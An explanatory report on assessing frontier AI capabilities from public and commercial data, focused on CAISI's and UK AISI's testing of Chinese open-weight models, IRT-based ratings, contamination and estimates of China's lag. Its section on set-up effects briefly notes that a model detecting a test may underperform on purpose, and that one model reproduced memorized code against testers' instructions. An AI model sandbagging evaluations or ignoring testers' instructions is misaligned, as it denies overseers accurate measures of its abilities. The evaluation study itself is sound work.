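# Using open-source and commercial data to assess frontier AI capabilities

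## What is being assessed, and from which sources

Assessing frontier AI capabilities means estimating what the most advanced AI systems can do, who can build them and how soon better ones will follow. Governments assess companies, including domestic ones, as well as rival countries, because private developers build nearly all of the leading systems. Much of the evidence is available to anyone, since developers publish papers and sell access to their models, chip makers report their revenue, and commercial satellites photograph data centers. In Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that phones, internet connections and commercial satellites had produced vast amounts of data that anyone can collect and analyze, and that new technologies were eroding a long-standing American advantage in intelligence. Usher, Kurata and colleagues went further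 in *Intelligence Innovation* (2024), a report for the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, and wrote that industry and private institutions now hold the advantage over governments in innovation.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at a given time. A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so outside testers can run it on their own machines for as long as they like. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, so testers can use it only through an online service that the developer controls and can change.

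A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. For frontier models, training compute passed 10^25 FLOP some years ago. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second, which is a speed and is easy to confuse with a total number of FLOP.

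### Four things to estimate

The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) divides the question of how good China is at AI into sixteen items. The bill would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to report to Congress within 180 days of enactment and then every year for three years. Senators Husted and Warner introduced it on August 7, 2026, and the American Institute of Physics's record of the bill, *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026), shows no further steps so far.

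Some of the items concern a model's capabilities: its benchmark scores, its skill at offensive cyber operations, its knowledge of biology and virology, and its ability to speed up AI research, all compared with the best American models. More of the items concern resources. The Secretaries would have to report how many computing operations went into training each model, which chips were involved, how the developer got them, where they are located, how much the factories that make them produce, and how much public money supports these efforts. Other items concern who uses the models, including the Chinese army, hospitals, schools and customers abroad, and how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) each model processes worldwide. One item concerns intentions, namely the goals for AI that the Chinese Communist Party has stated "explicitly and implicitly".

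Capability, resources, intentions and use need to be assessed separately, because one does not reliably indicate another. A developer short of chips may still produce a strong model through better algorithms or by training on the outputs of another developer's model. A country can put mediocre models into every office and clinic, and a company can announce aims that it lacks the hardware to pursue. Official statements tend to mix these categories. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told a Senate committee in March 2026 that China was "the most capable competitor" in AI and aimed to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. Her text is in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), a release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The written assessment,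 as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), adds that China is "driving AI adoption at scale". These statements give a ranking, an aim and a claim about use, but a reader could not work out from them what the best Chinese model can do or how many months it trails US models.

According to the South China Morning Post, a draft House spending bill would have the State Department use "independent, publicly available benchmarks" to track China's progress toward AI that does research and improves itself without human help. The department would compare the results with those of American systems over the same period.

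Most sources bear directly on only one of the four objects. The free datasets from Epoch AI, a research institute, are easy to sort this way. Its benchmark results, from its own tests and other people's, are evidence about capability. Its resource data include the training compute, parameter counts and cost of more than 3,700 models, as well as chip sales, chip shipments that it estimates from customs records, and the power supply and construction schedules of large data centers. Its data on use include survey answers and metadata from the ChatGPT conversations of 5,000 Americans. Its closest evidence about intentions is a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, since a company often advertises for staff before starting the work they will do.

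Inferring one object of assessment from another requires an added assumption, which is often less certain than the observation itself. Suppose trade records show 50,000 advanced chips reaching a Chinese company. To estimate capability from this, an analyst has to guess what share of the chips trained models and what share served customers, how long the training ran, how close the chips came to their rated speed, and how good the company's data and algorithms were. Two companies with the same chips can end up with quite different models. The reverse inference is no easier, since a high test score alone is poor evidence of what the model cost to train.

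Resources matter more for judging how soon a rival will improve, because tests can only cover existing models that the tester can access. A data center under construction will train future models, so its planned power supply and opening date are a rough guide to what its owner can attempt next year. The owner may be able to do more by renting machines elsewhere or finding a way to train with fewer operations.

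Intentions are the hardest of the four to infer from public material. A published plan is better evidence of what an organization wants others to expect than of what it will do. This is one reason governments still pay for secret intelligence collection.

### Open, commercial and classified sources

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is assessment built from publicly available information. *The INT of First Resort* (2024), the OSINT strategy of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines it slightly more broadly, as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a specific intelligence priority or gap. Under this definition, a Chinese company's annual report becomes OSINT only when an analyst uses it to answer a question that someone in government has asked.

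The official definitions of public and commercial information overlap. Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), publicly available information covers whatever is published, broadcast, accessible online, visible to a casual observer or available to the public "by subscription or purchase". Commercially available information is data of a type that firms customarily sell, lease or license to the public or to other non-government buyers. Shipping records that the public can get by subscription fit both definitions.

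Separating free from purchased material is still useful because anyone can reread a published paper, but only those who pay for an expensive dataset can recheck a figure drawn from it. The official definition of commercial information also includes data that companies knowingly and voluntarily supply for exclusive government use, which nobody else can obtain at any price. Agencies that buy data must make reasonable efforts to learn its original source and how the seller compiled it, which is a sensible rule for any buyer.

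Classified sources contain information that governments collect by secret means, such as agents, intercepted communications and government satellites, and that the law restricts. Assessments often combine classified sources with other kinds. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the report on China would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The public part would have to include the number of AI chips that leading Chinese producers made in the past year, the number they are likely to make in the next, and the spread of Chinese AI technology abroad. These items concern resources and use, and the bill does not require the public part to include test results or Beijing's goals.

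"Open-source" means something different in software than in intelligence. Open-source software is code released under a license that allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, and people often call open-weight models "open-source AI" too. Both senses appear in discussions of US policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* lists "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" among its aims, referring to software and models. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) covers an attempt in Congress to reform "open source intelligence", which uses news reports, purchased data and similar sources. An open-source assessment can therefore cover a closed model, for example when an analyst buys access to the model and tests it.

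### Who makes the assessments

The United States has 18 intelligence organizations. According to the ODNI strategy, the CIA's director oversees human sources and OSINT, the National Security Agency's director oversees intercepted signals, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's director oversees imagery and maps, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's director oversees the more technical field of measurements and signatures.

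The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models for the US government. The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for CAISI, the Department of Energy and the National Security Council to assess foreign frontier AI projects, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, sometimes before their release.

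Outside government, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies the talent, data and computing power behind AI and translates Chinese policy documents. CSET's *Reports* for September 2026 include a study of methods for verifying where AI chips are. Epoch AI estimates quantities that developers mostly do not disclose, especially training compute, and publishes the data for free. Commercial firms such as SemiAnalysis, which follows the chip and data center industries, sell much of their work to investors and companies.

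### Likelihood and confidence

All these assessments are uncertain, and American intelligence agencies have a fixed vocabulary for expressing how uncertain. It grew out of the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on those weapons was among those that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how intelligence products express uncertainty, and in 2007 Directive 203 turned that requirement into rules for analysts. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), strictly separates how likely an event is from how confident analysts are in their judgment.

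Likelihood is the chance that something happens or is the case. Analysts who express it in words must pick from this scale, preferably without mixing the two columns of terms:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
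| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how well supported a judgment is, based on the quantity and quality of the source material, the soundness of the reasoning and how well the analysts understand the topic. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst can have high confidence in a likelihood of only 50%, as with a fair coin landing heads. Conversely, an analyst might think it very likely that a company trained its model on smuggled chips but have low confidence in that judgment, because the whole story traces back to one anonymous reseller.

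Gabbard expressed a likelihood in her March remarks when she said that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", according to the ODNI text. If "likely" carries its official meaning in a speech, the agencies put the chance at 55% to 80%. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* reprints an example of a confidence statement from a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. The agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran "will not be technically capable" of making and reprocessing a bomb's worth of plutonium until roughly 2015. The commentary criticizes the sentence for giving no likelihood. Readers learn that the analysts trusted their evidence, but not whether "will not" meant a 99% chance or an 85% one.

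Analysts may not follow the scale closely. One practitioner, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it, and called it restrictive and cumbersome, though this is one person's experience. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that section 603 of the committee's latest authorization bill would nonetheless write the directive into law.

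Researchers outside government don't have to follow this rule, so "likely" in a think tank's report doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. They more often estimate quantities and attach a range, such as a 90% confidence interval for a model's training compute. In the directive's terms, that 90% is a likelihood, even though the range is called a confidence interval. An interval based on a developer's own published figures can be as wide as one based on guesses about its chips.

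## How governments test released models themselves

The most direct way to find out what a model can do is to run it. Once a developer releases a model, a government with enough staff and hardware can set it tasks and grade the results rather than rely on the developer's scores. CAISI has done this with several Chinese models and has published enough about its procedure for outsiders to follow the steps from the download to the final estimate.

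In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight public benchmarks and reported each score separately. K2 Thinking solved 93% of the problems in one set of competition mathematics, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5, but only 40% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Separate scores don't give an overall ranking, and a model may have been trained on the public questions. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had added unpublished tests and a statistical method that combines each model's scores into one figure.

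### From the download to the scores

CAISI first downloads the model's parameters, or weights, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and loads them onto cloud servers it controls. It then sets the reasoning effort to the maximum and follows the developer's recommendations for other settings, such as how much text the model can take in, how long its answers can be and how randomly it chooses words.

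Hosting a large model takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the security firm Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At 8 bits each, those parameters would fill more than twice the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, has asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for these tests.

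*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's report on an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), states that CAISI avoided both Z.ai's online service and other companies' copies of it. Using the developer's service would have been much easier, but CAISI warned that tests run through these services might give different results, especially on safeguards. The operator of a service can put filters in front of the model, add hidden instructions, shorten the reasoning to save money or swap in a new version without notice, whereas downloaded weights stay the same. The operator also receives every question a tester sends, so running a private test through the developer's service would give the developer the questions. CAISI has to query closed American models through cloud services, so in those tests its private questions do leave its own servers.

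Downloaded weights can come in more than one version. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per parameter instead of the original 16, because Z.ai seems to serve this compressed version to its users. Compression can reduce accuracy, and a wrong setting can reduce it far more. To check for both problems, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

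A match on these tests is good evidence that the model is running properly. It is no evidence against memorization, since a model that had memorized the answers would score just as well on CAISI's servers. Both tests also consist of short-answer questions, so they don't check the part of the set-up used for many of CAISI's other tasks, in which the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps.

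For agent tasks, the model needs a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. CAISI gives every model the same basic scaffold, the ReAct agent that comes with the testing software Inspect. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the output, then repeats these steps until it finishes or its budget runs out.

CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeated ones, count at an additional 2%. The small weight on repeats matters because an agent typically rereads the whole record of its work at each step. Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens and reads 300,000 new tokens, with 8 million input tokens in total, including repeats. It uses 400,000 + 69,000 + 160,000 = 629,000 weighted tokens. CAISI allows 1 million for some agent benchmarks and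 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, so this run would fit within the larger budget but exceed the smaller one.

### Contamination and held-out tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates scores because a model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Memorized material can help a model even when testers forbid its use. Irregular told Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

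A held-out benchmark reduces the problem by using unpublished questions. CAISI (2026) included two in its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI wrote the first, PortBench, itself. The model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and it earns credit for the hidden test cases that its version passes. The second is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The foundation calls this set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. CAISI describes both tests as uncontaminated, which is a somewhat stronger claim than "semi-private" supports.

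NIST is also using unpublished material outside CAISI's assessments. In July 2026, it announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

CAISI also chose its overall suite of benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance. Otherwise it could have run many tests and kept the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

### From the scores to one estimate of ability

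CAISI combines the scores with a method based on item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing. IRT estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

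p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The model's ability is θ and the task's difficulty is δ. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. If p is the probability of success, the odds, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. Fitting this equation means finding the values of θ and δ that best account for the whole table of results.

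The table for the V4 Pro assessment covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, although CAISI listed V4 Pro's scores on only nine. The method doesn't require every model to be tested on every benchmark. If an old model and a new one each share some tasks with a third, it can place all three on one scale.

CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so that benchmarks with many tasks would not dominate. As the only abstract reasoning benchmark among the nine listed, ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together.

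CAISI rates models' ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro is rated 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is rated 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, the same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a chance of about 61%.

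Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between roughly 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's chance on the first task is between 92% and 95%. These intervals assume the IRT model is right and the chosen tasks are the ones that matter.

The factor of 14 applies to single tasks. Averages over a benchmark show a smaller difference because they mix easy and hard tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 solved 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's overall odds were between four and five times as high. If V4 Pro had a 99% chance on half the tasks in a benchmark and a 1% chance on the rest, it would average 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average only 56%, because its chance of success would barely rise on the easy tasks and it would still fail most of the hard ones.

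### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. The table compares V4 Pro with three American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two from OpenAI. It shows the percentage of tasks each model solved or, for PortBench, the percentage of test cases it passed.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
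| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (imputed) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
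| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro is nearly level with the best American model in mathematics but far behind it in abstract reasoning, hacking and PortBench. Its overall rating is low despite its mathematics scores because all four models scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguish between them. Under IRT, a task gives the most information about a model that has a 50% chance of solving it, and less than a sixth as much about a model that has a 96% chance. The harder benchmarks therefore largely determine the ratings.

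One of those harder scores, V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, is partly a prediction. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used the IRT model to predict its results on the rest. The IRT model estimates V4 Pro's ability from the challenges it attempted, then calculates its chance of solving each of the others from their difficulty. The 32% is a reasonable estimate, but the predicted part can't serve as independent evidence that the IRT model is right.

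DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 points on the unpublished PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro, so the wider gap on PortBench isn't peculiar to DeepSeek. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, but the scores alone can't rule out contamination, in which several developers' models had seen the public bugs in training.

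DeepSeek reports stronger results for V4 Pro than CAISI does. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when V4 Pro was released. On CAISI's suite, it performs about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A model's capability lag is the time between its release and the earlier release of another model that performed equally well, so V4 Pro's lag is about six months longer on CAISI's suite than on DeepSeek's benchmarks.

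The disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of tests, and it doesn't mean that DeepSeek misreported anything. CAISI reproduced its score on GPQA-Diamond, and a developer can report every number honestly while picking benchmarks that suit its model. CAISI's chart of the disagreement is also selective, since it sets DeepSeek's benchmarks beside the tests in CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro trails and leaves out those on which it keeps up. The overall rating is a fairer basis for comparison because it includes both kinds.

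### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. It judged GLM-5.2 to be "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, though CAISI may not use "probably" in the strict sense that intelligence agencies do.

Some hedging was warranted because GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro in science, mathematics and SWE-Bench Verified. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, slightly below V4 Pro's 43.8%, with standard errors of around five points on both. Its largest lead was on the hacking challenges, where it solved 39% against V4 Pro's partly imputed 32%.

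Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. PortBench was by then the only unpublished test among the nine in CAISI's table of capability results. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added a public benchmark called ExploitBench. The gaps of about six months for GLM-5.2 and eight months for V4 Pro therefore come from different sets of tests, and this change may explain some of the apparent progress.

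The British government's tests provide a partial check on CAISI's cyber result. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which agrees with CAISI's result. On cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing longer attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

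In July 2026 the two governments jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. They published a preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for making the weights public. They ran only selected cyber tests, citing the specifics of K3's hosting setup.

The first was ExploitBench, which uses 41 security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 reached the last stage on none of the flaws,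 while the American models reached it on an average of 20.

For the second test, the institutes used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. K3 completed the whole path in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven out of ten. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45% for one success, and from 35% to 93% for seven. The average number of steps is probably a more reliable comparison, since it also uses information from the failed attempts.

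The network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Irregular tested its own copy of K3 on different tasks and also ranked it above GLM-5.2 and below the strongest closed models. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved none of the harder tasks that involve finding flaws in real software.

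K3's hacking results are weak evidence about its general ability. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on outputs of Anthropic's Claude, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little hacking. K3 could therefore be much closer to American models on other work, which the joint test didn't measure.

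### GLM-5.3

According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and CAISI published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on September 17. The Straits Times reported that CAISI considered it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems. Anthropic's own tests gave a similar result. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Anthropic's Mythos model, whose first version Anthropic had announced in the spring. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but finding that a rival's model nearly matches its own doesn't obviously serve its interests.

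Japan's AI Safety Institute also tests Chinese models. It reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### How the set-up affects the scores

A test can miss some of what a model can do, usually because of a bad prompt, an unsuitable scaffold or a budget that runs out too early. A model that detects a test may also underperform on purpose. Testers call this problem under-elicitation, and it can lower a model's score by more than the gap between models. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its mathematics tests without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends, the scores were 5% to 10% lower, enough to put GLM-5.2 behind models that it otherwise matches or beats.

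CAISI guards against understating a model's capabilities mainly by following the developer's recommendations, and reproducing published scores helps check how well this has worked. These safeguards are weaker for agent tasks. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Using the same scaffold and budget for every model keeps the comparison consistent, but it can put a model at a disadvantage if the developer trained it to work with a different scaffold, or if it needs more tokens than other models to reach an equally good answer.

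Results can differ even between CAISI's own reports. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In the joint report on Kimi K3 the same month, it scored 24.4% on the same benchmark. Chance is unlikely to explain the three-point difference, so the set-up or scoring had probably changed. The difference is small compared with the lead of the best American models, but it is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

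The order of the models can also change with different tasks and a different scaffold. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested seven models, using each to power its own system of four cooperating agents, which searched for flaws in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws in each run, and that GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw. The company included no Anthropic model, and the results are a poor guide to the frontier as a whole, but they show that a good scaffold and a well-defined task can bring cheap open-weight models level with some closed ones.

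Refusals are another source of error, because a model that declines to write an attack scores zero even if it could have written one. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards, such as filters around the model, switched off, so their scores overstate what an ordinary customer can get out of them. GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit-development tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals probably don't explain the Chinese models' lower scores.

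### Private tests and a single scale

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks private to protect against contamination. They have to trust that the tasks are sound, the grading is correct and the selection doesn't favor anyone. But seven of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro table are public, and anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and check those scores. CAISI also publishes its formula and token budgets, and said in May that it planned to release a detailed description of PortBench. Readers have only CAISI's word that it committed to a suite in advance.

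The results don't entirely support reducing a model's ability to a single number. V4 Pro is rated about 200 points below Opus 4.6. It does much worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 but slightly better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, a pattern that no single value of θ can reproduce. An employer who needs help with mathematics would rank the two models differently from one who needs old software rewritten, and reweighting the domains would change the ratings.

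The one-parameter model also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A common extension adds a second parameter for how sharply each task does so. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI publishes the individual scores beside the overall rating, and for GLM-5.2 it fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks.

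UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which tests attacks on a browser engine. They gave this estimate a wider confidence interval than the estimates for other models. The interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but it can't account for the possibility that skill at attacking a browser engine is a poor guide to other hacking skills.

### An evaluator with a stake

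CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the NIST announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A finding that the Chinese models had caught up would have been awkward for the department.

The later reports contain enough unwelcome results to suggest that CAISI doesn't simply write what its superiors would like. For example, CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare them. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. British and private tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 broadly agree with CAISI's ranking, but they cover only cyber tasks, and no comparable tests confirm the overall ratings.

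CAISI's independence has since come under more strain. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics worried that the center might alter or tone down its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

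The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The halt can't have been complete, since the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September. On November 24, the center asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. But committing to a set of benchmarks in advance doesn't prevent officials from withholding a whole assessment.

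## Why estimates of China's lag behind American models differ

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was two months behind its American rivals on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks and eight months behind on CAISI's. Estimates for later models vary almost as much. Most of the variation comes from what people choose to measure and how they convert scores into months, rather than from disagreement about what the models can do.

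### The estimates of 2026

Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, like CAISI's rating, is based on item response theory. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the ECI also has the second parameter that CAISI leaves out, for how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

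Two estimates cover only hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a lag of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes an October estimate of six to seven months.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, made the most recent calculation using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. He found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind on December 3, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

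Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, expresses the gap as a 2.7% difference on a leaderboard.

| Estimate | Models compared | Yardstick | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores, April | V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro with GPT-5 | benchmarks in five domains | about 8 months |
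| Epoch AI, May | best open-weight with best closed models | ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | a revised set of benchmarks | about 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 with closed models | cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 2–3 months |
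| Stanford HAI, 2026 | best American with best Chinese model | leaderboard | 2.7% |

Some estimates are so broad that they overlap with most others. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the lag at 3 to 12 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

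### A gap in points is not a gap in months

Stanford's percentage can't be converted into months and is hard to interpret even as a difference in quality. The AI Index bases it on ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and each model gets a rating similar to a chess player's. Models rated 1500 and 1460 differ by 2.7%, and the stronger one should win about 56% of the votes. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, the stronger model would win just as often, but the difference would shrink to 1.6%.

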